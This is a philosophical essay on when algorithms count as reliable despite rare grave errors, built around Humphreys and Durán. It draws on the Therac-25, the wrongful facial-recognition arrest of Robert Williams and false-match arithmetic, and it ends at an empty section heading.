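# Guarding against rare grave errors in reliable algorithms

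## What makes an algorithm reliable, and why rare grave errors are a problem

In philosophy, the epistemology of algorithms studies when people have good grounds for believing an algorithm's output. A common answer is that they do when the algorithm is reliable, which usually means that its outputs are correct most of the time. Systems that are almost always correct but on rare occasions gravely wrong are a problem for this answer. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, gave most of its patients the treatment their doctors had prescribed but gave a few of them massive overdoses. Counting the successful treatments would not have revealed the causes of the overdoses. Juan M. Durán's *Beyond transparency* (2025) traces them to software that nobody had validated thoroughly, tests too weak to catch the critical bugs, error messages that operators could not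 understand, and the lack of any backup to keep a software fault from hurting a patient.

The philosopher of science Paul Humphreys argued that a single grave error can defeat the claim that an algorithm is reliable. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) replied with four conditions under which people may keep, suspend or revise that claim. Humphreys and Durán both start from the observation that nobody can check most algorithms by reading through what they do.

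### Epistemic opacity

Humphreys pointed out that no human can check the computation behind a simulation line by line, as a mathematician can check a proof. He called this epistemic opacity and proposed a definition in 2004, which he repeated in a 2009 paper that Durán quotes. A process is *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, that is, the steps that bear on whether the result deserves belief. It is *essentially* opaque if the person could not know them all, given human limits.

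*Grounds for Trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) distinguishes two ways a computation can be opaque to a person. She may lack access to the steps, because the machine generates and discards them too fast. Or she may have access but be unable to survey them, that is, to check a finite chain of steps in a finite time. Most scientific simulations are opaque to everyone. In the paper's contrasting example, a programmer who understands a processor's circuits writes a program in machine code that prints "hello world", and it is not opaque to her because she can justify every step.

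One remedy is *transparency*, which justifies an output by displaying the functions, variables and values that produced it. A tool called LIME, for instance, fits a simple, readable model around a single prediction. If a system predicts that a patient has flu, LIME can show a doctor that sneezing and headache counted towards the prediction and the absence of fatigue counted against it.

In a 2004 passage that Durán quotes, Humphreys reasons that a human could in principle follow each step of a computation if someone slowed it down enough, so its opacity comes from its speed. But the computation is useful because it is fast, and humans cannot avoid needing that speed. He concluded that computational science has to drop the demand for transparency, and he left open what should replace it.

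Julian Newman, whom Durán and Formanek discuss, regards opacity as an avoidable symptom of poor software engineering, because a well-built program has modules that help programmers find and correct errors. Durán and Formanek answer that good engineering also creates opacity, since programmers deliberately hide the details of one layer from those who work on the next. They seem right about large programs, but Newman is still partly right, because most of the faults that Durán lists for the Therac-25 are the kind that better engineering practice would have caught.

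If people cannot justify an algorithm's output by examining how the algorithm works, they have to justify it on other grounds. The most familiar is the algorithm's record of getting things right, and philosophers already had a theory of justification based on similar grounds.

### Process reliabilism, and two senses of "reliable"

Alvin Goldman proposed *process reliabilism* in 1979. On this view, a belief is justified if the process that formed it tends to produce true beliefs. *Reliabilism and its Rivals* (Beddor 2026), a recent survey of the debate, repeats Goldman's lists of reliable processes (perception, memory and good reasoning) and unreliable ones (wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation). The believer need not be able to say why the process works. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* gives the stock example of the chicken-sexer, who can tell male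 chicks from female ones with great success but has no idea how. The theory appealed to people who work with opaque machines because it doesn't require them to explain how the machines work.

Reliabilists allowed for error from the start. Beddor notes that most set the threshold for reliability below 100 percent, so a belief can be justified and still false. Goldman did not think anyone could state the threshold exactly, just as no one can state the exact price at which something becomes expensive.

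The meaning of "tends to" is less settled. It can mean an observed frequency, the share of true beliefs among those the process has produced so far. It can also mean a propensity, roughly how often the process would produce true beliefs over a suitable range of cases, whether or not they have come up. Goldman listed "is probable", in both senses, among the terms that a theory of justification may use. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which the two senses lead to different verdicts. A man blind from birth gains perfect sight through surgery, wakes up, mistakes a lifelike stuffed cat for a real one and dies of fright. His vision has produced exactly one belief, and it was false. The observed frequency of true beliefs is therefore zero, yet hardly anyone would call his new eyesight unreliable.

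Durán prefers to understand reliability as a propensity. He follows the philosopher William Alston, for whom a reliable instrument is one that would usually give good results over an appropriate range of cases. He describes Humphreys as a frequentist, but says that nothing in his own chapter depends on the choice between the two views.

The difference between an algorithm's observed success rate and its propensity to be right matters a good deal for rare grave errors. Suppose an algorithm has produced N outputs, of which k were wrong. Its observed success rate is 1 − k/N, and one more wrong output among the N would lower that rate by 1/N, which is a thousandth of a percentage point when N is 100,000. If the only wrong output in 100,000 came from a kind of input that turns up once in 100,000 uses and on which the algorithm always fails, the observed rate is 99.999 percent, but the propensity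 to be right on that kind of input is zero. Someone who thinks in propensities therefore has a reason to take one bad output seriously even before considering how much harm it did, since it may be the first sample from a range of cases in which the algorithm nearly always fails.

It is hard to decide which range of cases to use when judging reliability. Vision is reliable in good light but not in the dark, so whether a belief formed at dusk comes from a reliable process depends on how broadly we describe that process. Epistemologists call this the generality problem, and Beddor ranks it among the main challenges to reliabilism. Algorithms face much the same problem. Software may be reliable when described as matching faces but unreliable when described as matching half-covered faces.

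### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Formanek adapted Goldman's theory to computer simulations and called their version *computational reliabilism*. On this view, a researcher is justified in believing a simulation's result, even without surveying the computation, if the simulation is a reliable process, one that yields trustworthy results most of the time.

Durán and Formanek made one substantial change to Goldman's account. Goldman requires only that the process be reliable, and nobody has to show that it is. Durán and Formanek thought this fit science poorly, because scientists spend much of their effort showing that their processes are reliable, and because a simulation can inherit faults from its parts. Their example is a model of residential segregation whose starting positions come from a random-number generator that does not produce random numbers. So they let a researcher rely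 on a simulation without inspecting its steps, but they ask her for reasons to trust the methods used to show that it is reliable. Those methods may rest on further methods, and Durán and Formanek concede that they cannot say where the chain ends.

Durán and Formanek name four sources of reliability. The first is verification and validation. In verification, programmers check that the program correctly solves the equations of the underlying model, and in validation they compare its results with measurements of the real system. Another source is robustness analysis, in which researchers build several different models and look for results that all of them share. Marco Ajelli and colleagues did this with two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one built from individual people and the other from movements between subpopulations. The two predictions of when the epidemic would peak were close,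 but the predictions of how many people it would reach differed by 5 to 10 percent. The researchers traced this gap to a simplifying assumption about how people mix in the subpopulation model. On Durán and Formanek's account, the agreement about the peak is a reason to believe the predicted timing.

A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations is another source, since programmers reuse techniques that have worked and drop those that have failed. The last source is expert knowledge, because experts choose the assumptions and know the range a sensible result should fall in. Durán and Formanek consider expert knowledge rather weak on its own, since it can be idiosyncratic. They rate verification and validation as stronger because of the mathematics behind them.

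In *Beyond transparency*, Durán extended the account from simulations to algorithms in general, especially machine learning, and regrouped the sources. He now uses the term *reliability indicators* for the methods, metrics, bodies of knowledge and social practices that give grounds for calling an algorithm reliable, and he sorts them into three types.

Technical indicators concern how people specify, code, run and maintain the algorithm. For example, developers of a program that forecasts the course of a disease can compare its forecasts with the records of earlier patients with the same form of the disease.

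Scientific indicators concern how far the algorithm embodies the concepts, models and theories of its field. Durán's favourite example is BenevolentAI, a system researchers used to identify baricitinib, a rheumatoid arthritis drug, as a treatment for COVID-19. Its builders included a graph of known relations between diseases, genes and drugs, so its suggestions are already connected to medical knowledge.

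Social indicators are the debates, tests and replications through which a community accepts or rejects an algorithm and its outputs. After the announcement about baricitinib, Favalli and colleagues warned that the drug could weaken the body's defences against other viruses, which would be especially dangerous for patients with poor immunity. The researchers who had proposed the drug largely accepted this concern and the limit it placed on where the system's advice holds.

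Durán thinks that technical and scientific indicators can be insufficient even together. He cites a neural network, discussed by Rich Caruana and colleagues, that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low risk. The finding was statistically accurate, but physicians distrusted the system because they thought its predictions were based on everyone receiving the same care, when they actually reflected care that varied with the patient's background. A doctor who took "low risk" to mean "needs less treatment" could have made a dangerous mistake.

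Durán acknowledges that he leaves open how to weigh the indicators when they conflict. He is less clear about whether the indicators make an algorithm reliable or are only evidence that it is. In the preprint of the chapter, a reliable algorithm is one that gives true outputs most of the time, and the indicators are means to that end. In the abstract of the printed version (Durán 2026, in *Beyond Transparency*), the indicators "determine" reliability, and "determine" can be read either way. The evidential reading seems more plausible, and it implies that an algorithm can satisfy every known indicator and still be unreliable.

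In *Reliability in Machine Learning*, Grote, Genin and Sullivan raise a different worry. A history of good use and the trust of experts matter only where the surrounding practice is already in good order, and machine learning tends to unsettle the practices it enters. Judges, for instance, do not agree on how far to rely on an algorithm's estimate of risk. Computational reliabilism may therefore presuppose the very understanding it should provide of how much these systems deserve belief. The objection is strongest for new uses, which have no history yet.

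### Errors too rare to change the success rate

In the standard theory of machine learning, as Grote and colleagues describe it, the accuracy of a classifier f is the probability that f(X) = Y, where X is an input and Y its correct label, drawn at random from the same source as the training data. Developers estimate accuracy by counting correct predictions on data they have held back from training. The estimate is unbiased if they never use those data to choose the classifier, but it does not measure accuracy on inputs from a different source. Accuracy also counts all errors equally, so letting an advertisement through lowers a spam filter's accuracy as much as deleting a court summons does.

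Humphreys objected to this equal weighting in a 2020 talk, *Neural nets: Why reliabilism is an inappropriate epistemology for them*, which exists as a video recording. Philosophers know the argument mainly through Durán's report, so their understanding of its details depends on how accurately it conveys the talk.

The talk contains a definition of what it takes for an instrument, a term that here includes algorithms, to provide a basis for knowledge. Let F be a fact. An instrument provides a basis for knowledge that F if and only if three things hold:

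- the instrument contains an output, R, that represents something;
- R is an accurate representation of F, or of another fact that entails F;
- a reliable process formed R, where a reliable process is one that produces a high proportion of accurate outputs.

A *misrepresentation* is an output that does not match the fact as closely as the relevant community requires. By this definition alone, a misrepresentation affects only the case in which it occurs. The instrument gives no basis for knowledge in that case, because its output is inaccurate, but a high proportion of its other outputs are still accurate.

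Humphreys needs a further premise to get from one bad output to a verdict on the whole instrument, and he supplies it by comparing the instrument with a person. We have to balance an agent's rate of success against the severity of the agent's mistakes, and serious enough mistakes can undermine the belief that the agent "truly knows what they are talking about". He calls a misrepresentation a *statistically insignificant but serious error*, or SIS-Error, when it is egregious enough to undermine that belief but so rare that it barely changes the success rate. On Durán's reading, an SIS-Error warrants revoking the judgement that the algorithm is reliable. In the words Durán quotes from the talk, Humphreys makes the slightly weaker claim that serious errors *can* undermine it. Whether one such error should be enough is easier to judge from actual wrongful arrests than from the definition.

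Humphreys offers no test for when an error is grave enough to qualify. Durán assumes that the relevant community can recognise such errors, and adds that they need not be defined by any moral or political feature. This keeps the dispute within the theory of knowledge, but in most of the gripping examples the error is grave because it hurt someone. Smart, James and colleagues (2020) argue in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* that in some high-stakes fields people need a moral justification for relying on machine learning as well as an epistemic one, and that reliabilism does not supply the moral one. Durán could agree and reply that he set out to answer only the epistemic question. But then a community picking out SIS-Errors will be using a sense of gravity that his theory does not explain.

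### Where the errors come from

Durán draws the causes of error from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who complained in 2019 that when deep learning goes wrong, its users have no idea what to fix because they cannot tell whether the fault lies in the program, the method or a change in the environment. Durán treats these possibilities as three classes of error and connects each with the indicators that should have guarded against it.

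| Class of error | Example | Type of indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Fault in the program | A number outgrows the space that the programmers set aside for it | Technical |
| Fault in the method | Developers choose a technique that does not suit the task, or implement a concept wrongly | Scientific |
| Change in the environment | People start to wear masks, and the software identifies faces by the curve of the mouth | Technical or social |

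The classes are less distinct than the table suggests, as Durán grants that they overlap and that the errors are hard to isolate. In his detailed discussion of the masked faces, a scientific indicator fails, though he had not linked that type to changes in the environment. He also moves poor programming from the first class to the second later in the paper. These problems do not invalidate the mapping, but an investigator could not use it alone to trace a bad output to the indicator at fault.

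Durán uses the mapping to diagnose SIS-Errors, arguing that they arise when an indicator was *inadequate*, *incorrect* or *missing*. An indicator is inadequate when it gives grounds for trust only in certain circumstances and people have relied on it in others. It is incorrect when it never gave good grounds for trust, as when researchers treat high accuracy at sorting photographs as evidence that they have found features that mark someone as a criminal. It is missing when nobody thought to check for what went wrong.

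A reviewer of the paper remarked that ordinary, harmless errors can have the same three origins, and Durán agreed in principle. The diagnosis therefore does not explain what is special about grave errors. It is also easy to make in hindsight, because the three origins cover nearly everything that can be wrong with a reason to trust an algorithm. It is much harder to identify the faulty indicator before the algorithm has made a grave error.

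### The four conditions

Durán first distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. Random errors are sporadic faults that do not recur when the computation is repeated. A systematic error has a lasting cause in the design, data, assumptions or context, and is reproducible in principle. One of his conditions separates random errors from systematic ones, and the other three match the three ways an indicator can fail.

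- *The anti-bad-luck condition.* If an algorithm gives the same grave error in two or more independent runs under similar conditions, this is strong evidence of a systematic fault. If the error was a random one-off, its users had bad luck, and they may go on calling the algorithm reliable.
- *Conditional reliability*, for inadequate indicators. An indicator supports trust in a new setting only if the methods and standards behind it are also reliable there. Where they are not, users suspend their judgement until the old conditions return or someone adapts the algorithm.
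- *The anti-defeat clause*, for incorrect indicators. People may keep an indicator until a better one is available to them that would lead them to stop believing the output. They must then revise their judgement and take up the better indicator.
- *Strengthened social scrutiny*, for missing indicators. The relevant community debates and checks outputs in critical cases, and its verdict can override every other indicator. Durán calls this "supercharging" the social indicators.

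Goldman held that a belief is justified only if the person has no other reliable process available that would have led her to give it up. The anti-defeat clause has much the same form, but refers to indicators instead of processes. Durán uses "conditionally reliable" to mean reliable within stated conditions of use. The phrase is also Goldman's, but he applied it to processes such as deduction, which yield mostly true beliefs provided that the beliefs fed into them are true.

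Strengthened social scrutiny is a change in Durán's position. In 2018 he and Formanek ranked formal methods near the top and warned that individual expertise can be idiosyncratic. He now allows that a community's judgement can outrank a technical result. Durán describes this as a partial return to a human-centred epistemology and accepts that it brings in the conflicts and half-solutions of any social debate.

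### Two meanings of "prevent"

Durán's reply to Humphreys is less clear than it should be about the purpose of the conditions. In the abstract, he describes them as "designed to prevent SIS-Errors and thus preserve algorithmic reliability". But in the body, he leaves the prevention of errors to the literature on design and coding, and says he wants to make it less likely that people must revoke their judgement of reliability *when* SIS-Errors occur. He discusses only in passing how to build the conditions into an algorithm.

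Preventing a Therac-25 overdose is different from keeping a justified judgement about the machine. Keeping a justified judgement means knowing, after an overdose, whether to go on trusting the machine, stop trusting it for the time being, or change the grounds for trusting it. Someone could do this perfectly without protecting any patient from an overdose.

The aims sometimes overlap. A hospital that suspends its trust in a machine and switches it off prevents whatever the machine would have done next. Durán himself comes close to the preventive reading when he remarks that a suitable indicator would have kept a certain patient's false record from arising. But the anti-bad-luck condition applies only after a grave error has happened and someone reruns the computation. So perhaps only some of the conditions prevent errors. We can tell which ones do only by examining actual failures, checking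 whether following a condition would have stopped the error and whether, once the error had happened, the condition would have led people to believe the right thing about the algorithm.

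## Wrongful arrests and whether one grave error ends reliability

Durán illustrates Humphreys' objection with an imagined forensic algorithm that has always identified the right suspect from a picture of a face, until one day it picks out an innocent person. He adds that forensic experts normally have a safeguard, because they also use other evidence, above all DNA. In actual wrongful arrests, however, the software's record was not flawless beforehand, and in the best-documented case the other evidence came from the same video as the picture police used for the search.

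### How Detroit police came to arrest Robert Williams

The arrest of Robert Williams in January 2020 was the first of its kind to become widely known in the United States. In *Expert Witness Report by Dr. Michael C King* (2023), King, a biometrics researcher hired by Williams's lawyers, reconstructed the search from case files and the testimony of police staff. The lawyers, some of them from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), give the rest of the account in the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023), which contains allegations, not court findings.

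On 2 October 2018 a man in a baseball cap took five watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. Security cameras filmed him from above and at a distance, with the cap shading his face. In March 2019 Detroit police sent three stills from the video to the Michigan State Police and asked for a face recognition search.

An analyst there chose one still as the *probe image*, the picture that the software compares with a database. King estimates that the face in it measured about 43 by 44 pixels, with 17 to 20 pixels between the eyes. Vendors have told him that their programs can work with about 35 pixels between the eyes if everything else is nearly ideal. He knows of no large test on faces this small.

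The software turns a face into a *template*, a mathematical description of its features, and scores how similar it is to each template in the database. Michigan's database held about 49 million images, including licence photos and mugshots. The state police searched it with two matching programs, one from Rank One Computing and one from NEC, and each listed the 243 highest-scoring images. An expired licence photo of Williams came ninth on the Rank One list. His current licence photo was also in the database, but neither program listed it, and the NEC list had no photo of him. A separate search in an FBI system returned no candidates.

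The analyst picked Williams out of the 486 images and compared his face with the thief's, feature by feature. Her form listed 13 features. She recorded only five (eyes, nose, mouth, cheeks and facial hair) and did not mark the other eight as hidden. A supervisor approved her choice within four minutes. The report sent to Detroit had a warning in bold capitals that it was an investigative lead and not probable cause for an arrest.

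A Detroit detective then put a photo of Williams in a line-up of six. According to the complaint, a shop assistant had spoken to the thief face to face, but Shinola did not want to force its staff to appear in court. So the detective showed the photos to a security contractor who had only watched the video. She already knew that face recognition had produced a match. She compared the photos with a still from the video and chose Williams.

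The detective's warrant request mentioned a face recognition "hit" and the contractor's identification. The complaint alleges that it did not mention that the contractor had never seen the thief in person. A magistrate approved the warrant in August 2019. On 9 January 2020 police arrested Williams outside his home in front of his wife and daughters and held him for about 30 hours. Four days after the arrest, the detective concluded that Williams was not the man in the video.

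### Where the error was

Humphreys' argument concerns a misrepresentation by an algorithm, so it matters what the software's output represented. If we read each of the 243 images on a list as a claim that this person is the thief, at least 242 of those claims are false in every search, assuming no one appears on the list twice. King puts the error rate at 99.6 percent in the best case, which is too high to be statistically insignificant. If we instead read the list as a claim that these images scored highest, it was accurate, and King concludes that the system did what the state police had configured it to do.

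The software did not make a rare and grave error on either reading. We find one only if we judge the whole process, from the probe image to the arrest. Schmidt and Blatt argue in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* (2026) that reliability is a property of this larger process, since the process includes the people who interpret the output. Durán accepts in a footnote that a process is broader than its algorithm, but in his forensic example he treats the misidentification as the algorithm's own error.

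The witness check failed because the witness was likely to repeat the software's mistake. Suppose that a search leads police to the wrong person one time in ten, and that an independent witness would confirm a wrong suspect one time in ten. Both would fail together one time in a hundred. But a false match usually looks like the culprit, as the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Due to False Facial Recognition* (2026) points out, so a witness shown that person among random faces is likely to choose him. Both then fail together close to one time in ten. In Williams's case, the witness had no information beyond the video, so her choice added almost no evidence to the software's match.

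### The known cases and what police have changed

The ACLU knew of at least seven such arrests in the United States around mid-2024 and had counted 15 by June 2026. The latest figure, at least 16, comes from Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, as reported in Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother* on 29 September 2026. In March 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gave a lower figure of at least nine documented cases, so the total seems to depend on which cases each organisation accepts.

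None of these counts comes with a number of searches, so they do not give an error rate. The number of searches is probably large, as 221 agencies have access to one Florida system alone. The counts of wrongful arrests are probably too low because, according to an ACLU lawyer cited by Attack of the Fanboy, some police officers deliberately avoid noting that they used the technology. The claim that wrongful arrests are too rare to change the success rate of face recognition is therefore an assumption.

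Some of the arrests followed correct matches. Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* describes a sex offender who sent an undercover officer two photos copied from another man's Facebook page. The software correctly identified the man in the photos, who had nothing to do with the crime, but police wrongly inferred that he had sent them and arrested him.

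Something similar may have happened to Angela Lipps, an innocent grandmother from Tennessee who spent almost six months in jail over bank thefts in North Dakota. Fargo police had searched with the photo on a fake identity card the thief had used. The police chief at the time later admitted that his officers wrongly believed the software had also analysed the banks' security footage. He also pointed out that the person pictured on a fake card may not be the person who used it. Police in neighbouring West Fargo reportedly saw the same match but declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated it.

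Detroit settled Williams's lawsuit in June 2024. Under the terms described in the ACLU's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation's Strongest Police Department Policy*, police may not arrest anyone based on a facial recognition match alone, or on a line-up that directly follows one. They also may not hold a line-up unless independent evidence links the suspect to the crime. The city must audit its cases back to 2017, and the court can enforce the agreement for four years. The ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition* adds that examiners must tell detectives, courts and lawyers what made a search less reliable. In Fargo, the former police chief said after the Lipps case became public that the department had banned this way of using the software, the Hungarian news site Origo reported in *Hat hónapig volt börtönben egy nagymama egy MI-alapú arcfelismerő tévedése miatt* (2026).

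Rules like these help only if police follow them. According to the complaint, Detroit barred face recognition in non-violent theft cases more than three months before officers arrested Williams, but it did not make detectives apply the new rules to searches they had already run. In the lawsuit covered by Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, Lipps's lawyers cite a North Dakota policy against relying on a match alone.

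A technical barrier would depend less on an officer's memory. King recommends a quality gate, which rejects any probe image below a set resolution or brightness. Most commercial systems have one, although users can switch it off. In effect, a quality gate applies Durán's condition of conditional reliability before anyone sees a list of candidates, and it would probably have stopped the search that led to Williams. The anti-bad-luck condition could only have helped diagnose the fault. If the analyst had run the same still through the same program again, she would presumably have got the same list, which would have indicated that the fault was systematic.

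### Rare per comparison, expected per search

Better software would not remove the problem, because of the size of the databases. The *false match rate* is the probability that the software declares a match between pictures of two different people. Suppose it is one in a million, and police search ten million faces for someone who is not among them. If p is the false match rate and N the number of faces, the expected number of false candidates is

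N × p = 10,000,000 × 0.000001 = 10.

If a search makes N = 10 million independent comparisons, each with a false match probability of p = one in a million, the probability of at least one false candidate is 1 − (1 − p)^N, or about 99.995 percent. The software therefore returns an innocent person in almost every such search, even though it is right in 99.9999 percent of its comparisons. To average one false candidate per hundred searches, it would need a false match rate of one in a billion.

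Even when the right person is in the database and the software finds him, the police still have about eleven candidates, ten of them innocent. They cannot know in advance whether he is in the database. King likewise points out that if a system always returns a fixed number of candidates and the person is absent, every candidate is false, however good the software is.

A single false match rate is a generous assumption. King cites tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an American government agency, in which the rate often differed between demographic groups by factors of 10 to more than 100. For a group whose rate is ten times the one in the example, a million faces are enough to produce ten false candidates. The gap may be closing. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*, which covers a lawsuit by Robert Dillon,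 a white man, notes that the top-ranked programs now show very small differences between groups.

Whether an error counts as statistically insignificant therefore depends on what we divide by. Ten false matches are negligible among ten million comparisons, but a detective forms beliefs about candidates, not about the millions of people the software has ruled out. The rate per comparison is therefore very little help in judging whether a particular candidate is guilty. A frequentist who calls the software reliable because of that rate has chosen the wrong denominator, however grave the errors are.

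### Does a single grave error always end reliability?

We can lay out Humphreys' argument, as Durán reports it, like this:

1. An algorithm gives people a basis for knowledge only if its outputs come from a reliable process.
2. Whether a process is reliable depends on how grave its errors are, as well as on how many of its outputs are accurate.
3. A single SIS-Error is always grave enough to end reliability.
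4. This algorithm has produced an SIS-Error.
5. So people should revoke their judgement that it is reliable.

The third premise is the strongest, and Humphreys may not have needed the word "always", which Durán supplied. Durán objects that errors are inevitable, so the premise requires more than any theory of knowledge can deliver. Human experts would also fail this test, since a doctor who has practised for forty years has probably made at least one terrible mistake.

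Another objection is that the third premise makes reliability depend on how often people use an algorithm. Suppose a good program makes a grave error once in 100,000 uses and a poor one once in 1,000. After a million uses, the good program has almost certainly made at least one. After a hundred uses, the poor one has about a 90 percent chance of having made none. Under the premise, people would probably have to stop judging the better program reliable but could still judge the worse one reliable.

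Humphreys has a better case if "egregious" means absurd rather than harmful, because his comparison between an algorithm and a person works best on that reading. If a surgeon says that the heart is in the leg, we stop trusting her on everything else, even if nobody gets hurt, because no competent surgeon could believe it. One absurd output can be equally informative about an algorithm. In a well-known case that Durán mentions, a program meant to tell huskies from wolves classified images by the snow in the background instead of the animal. If it labelled even one husky a wolf because of the snow, we would have good reason to doubt its other answers.

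The error in Detroit was different, because even a competent matcher will sometimes confuse two similar faces in a blurred picture. The case gave people good reason to stop trusting searches of that kind, because it revealed that the probe image was tiny and that the witness knew nothing the police did not. But it would have revealed the same faults if the detective had checked Williams's whereabouts and dropped the matter without an arrest. The harm led people to investigate, and what they learned about the process gave them reason to distrust it. So the third premise seems false as it stands, though it is plausible for errors that reveal a general lack of competence.

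### Ways to make gravity count

Someone who rejects the third premise can still agree with Humphreys that gravity matters, for example by weighting errors by *expected loss*. If an error of kind i has probability pᵢ and causes a loss Lᵢ, the expected loss per output is the sum of the products pᵢ × Lᵢ. Suppose one program makes 1,000 trivial errors in 100,000 outputs, each causing a loss of one unit, and another makes a single error in the same number of outputs, causing a loss of 10,000 units. The second program is more accurate, at 99.999 percent against 99 percent, but it does ten times as much damage.

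Expected loss answers the complaint that a success rate treats all errors alike. It doesn't support automatic revocation, since a grave error adds little to the expected loss if it is rare enough. It also requires a figure for the harm of a night in jail, and the harm an error does depends on how people use the output. A false candidate does very little harm if a detective rules him out with one phone call. Expected loss is useful for deciding whether a police force should use a system in a certain way, but it is a poor measure of whether the system's outputs are true.

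The philosopher Duncan Pritchard has defended *safety* as a condition on knowledge. A belief is safe if it could not easily have been false, given how the person formed it. Safety depends on how much would have had to be different for the belief to be false, not on how probable an error was or how much harm the error would do. If someone holds one lottery ticket among millions and believes, before hearing the result, that she has lost, her belief is very probably true. But it is not safe, because she would have won if a few balls had fallen differently.

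Safety fits the Detroit search well. The state police had two matching programs and two licence photos of Williams, and only one of the four pairings put him on a list. Even if the ninth man on that list had been the thief, the detective would have been right by luck, because a different program would have led the analyst to someone else. An analyst can check for this by searching again with another still or program and seeing whether the same person comes up.

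But ordinary safety does not depend on how grave an error would be either. We would have to add that graver errors require a wider margin, and nobody can measure such margins exactly. Safety also applies to one belief at a time. An unsafe match from a 43-pixel face is a reason to distrust matches from similar pictures, but not matches between two good passport photos. This seems a more sensible response to the Williams case than distrusting the software altogether.

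### Raising the standard with the stakes

The remaining option is to demand a higher success rate where errors would do more harm. Philosophers of science discuss this idea in the debate about *inductive risk*, the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. Heather Douglas argued in 2000 that scientists should consider the consequences of such mistakes when deciding how much evidence is enough. One of her examples was the study of tumours in rats exposed to dioxins. Classifying doubtful slides as cancerous could lead to needless regulation, while classifying them as healthy could leave the public exposed to harmful chemicals.

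*Pragmatic encroachment* is the stronger claim that the practical stakes can affect whether a belief is justified or amounts to knowledge. The standard examples are the bank cases of Keith DeRose and Jason Stanley, which Schmidt and Blatt retell. You drive past your bank on a Friday, see a long queue, and decide to come back on Saturday because you remember that the bank is open then. If missing the deposit would cost you a small fine, most people would say that you know the bank will be open, but if missing it would be disastrous, many would say that you don't know until you have checked. DeRose explains the difference by what "know" means in different conversations, while Stanley holds that the stakes affect the knowledge itself, so Stanley's explanation fits the name better.

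Schmidt and Blatt apply the idea to computational reliabilism, which has no fixed threshold for calling a process reliable. They argue that the threshold should rise with the moral stakes, and that false positives and false negatives may need separate limits, and so may different social groups. They also think a person who vouches for a system needs to give more elaborate reasons when more is at stake. They do not say how high the threshold should be in any particular case.

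A simple calculation gives one possible answer. Let r be the probability that an output is right, B the benefit of relying on it when it is right, and L the loss when it is wrong. Relying on it is worthwhile on average if r × B is greater than (1 − r) × L, which means r must be greater than L / (B + L). If L is nine times B, r must be above 90 percent, and if L is 999 times B, r must be above 99.9 percent.

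This approach does not support revocation after one error either. A single SIS-Error hardly changes r, and people usually know the stakes beforehand, as everyone in Detroit knew that a wrongful arrest is serious. If face searches on poor images are not reliable enough to justify an arrest, they never were, and the police should have concluded that before they arrested Williams. On this view, the error can show that people set the threshold too low, but they had made that mistake before the error occurred.

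*Purists* in epistemology reject pragmatic encroachment. They hold that the stakes affect what we should do, but that justification depends only on evidence and how likely we are to be right. Suppose two officers read the same report about Williams, and one is deciding whether to phone him and the other whether to jail him. A purist would say that both have equally good grounds for believing he is the thief, and that these grounds are good enough for a phone call but not for an arrest. On this view, the formula above determines when people should act on a belief and has no bearing on whether the belief is justified.

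The purist view seems better for judging algorithms. Otherwise the same program, with the same record and inputs, would become less reliable whenever someone put it to a more dangerous use, and two people could disagree about its reliability while agreeing on everything it does. The state police's warning also fits the purist view, since it allowed further investigation but not an arrest on the same evidence.

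The purist does need people to have a usable estimate of how likely an output is to be right, and face recognition often doesn't provide one. King explains that similarity scores are not statistical degrees of confidence and that no single score counts as a match for every program. Biometric Update describes another Jacksonville case in which the software reportedly identified an innocent man "at 85 percent accuracy". An officer could easily take that to mean an 85 percent chance of guilt.

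Purism is also awkward for Humphreys. Under purism, if an SIS-Error is grave because of the harm it does, that harm is a reason to be careful with the algorithm, but not a reason to think the algorithm's other outputs are less likely to be true.

### BenevolentAI and baricitinib

Durán offers his own counterexample to the claim that one SIS-Error always warrants revocation. BenevolentAI proposed treating COVID-19 with baricitinib, which can make patients with weak immune systems more vulnerable to other viruses, such as the one that causes shingles. Durán argues that we should not call BenevolentAI unreliable for this, because its proposal still holds for other patients, and an SIS-Error in one context may not be one in another.

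The example probably does not contain an SIS-Error at all. An SIS-Error has to be a misrepresentation, and the output was only that baricitinib might treat COVID-19. A higher risk of shingles does not make that false, just as aspirin still relieves headaches if it also irritates the stomach. The output would have been a misrepresentation if it had stated that the drug was safe for everyone, but Durán does not claim that it did. He could say that the relevant fact is whether the drug suits a particular patient, which would make the proposal wrong for some patients, but the output did not cover individual patients. The example shows that an output can lead to harm without being false, as the correct match in the Facebook case did.

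Randomised trials provided the evidence that baricitinib works. In ACTT-2, an American-led trial, patients who received it with the antiviral remdesivir recovered in a median of seven days, against eight for those on remdesivir alone. They also had fewer new infections, about 6 percent against 11 percent, which is somewhat reassuring about the side effect that worries Durán, at least for patients like those in the trial. COV-BARRIER found no significant difference in its main measure, whether patients got worse, but 8 percent of those on baricitinib died within 28 days, compared with 13 percent of the others. In Britain's RECOVERY trial, with more than 8,000 patients, the figures were 12 and 14 percent. Durán's description of the drug as "highly effective" is therefore rather generous, though the lower death rates are important.

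These results would have justified doctors in using baricitinib even if a chemist had picked the drug at random. Nobody had a long enough record of BenevolentAI's proposals to calculate a success rate, and a single successful drug adds only one case. Durán could reply that he counts clinical trials among the social indicators of reliability, but a trial of baricitinib is mainly evidence about baricitinib. If the drug had failed, doctors would have stopped using it and learned little about the system's next proposal.

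A system that proposes candidates can be useful even if most of its proposals are wrong, provided that someone tests them before anybody gets hurt. Researchers tested baricitinib on thousands of patients before it became a standard treatment. The detective in Detroit could have tested his candidate with much less effort by checking where Williams was at the time of the theft. According to the complaint, the detective would have learned that Williams was driving home from work outside the city.

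## Miscounted votes, faulty processors and errors that do not repeat

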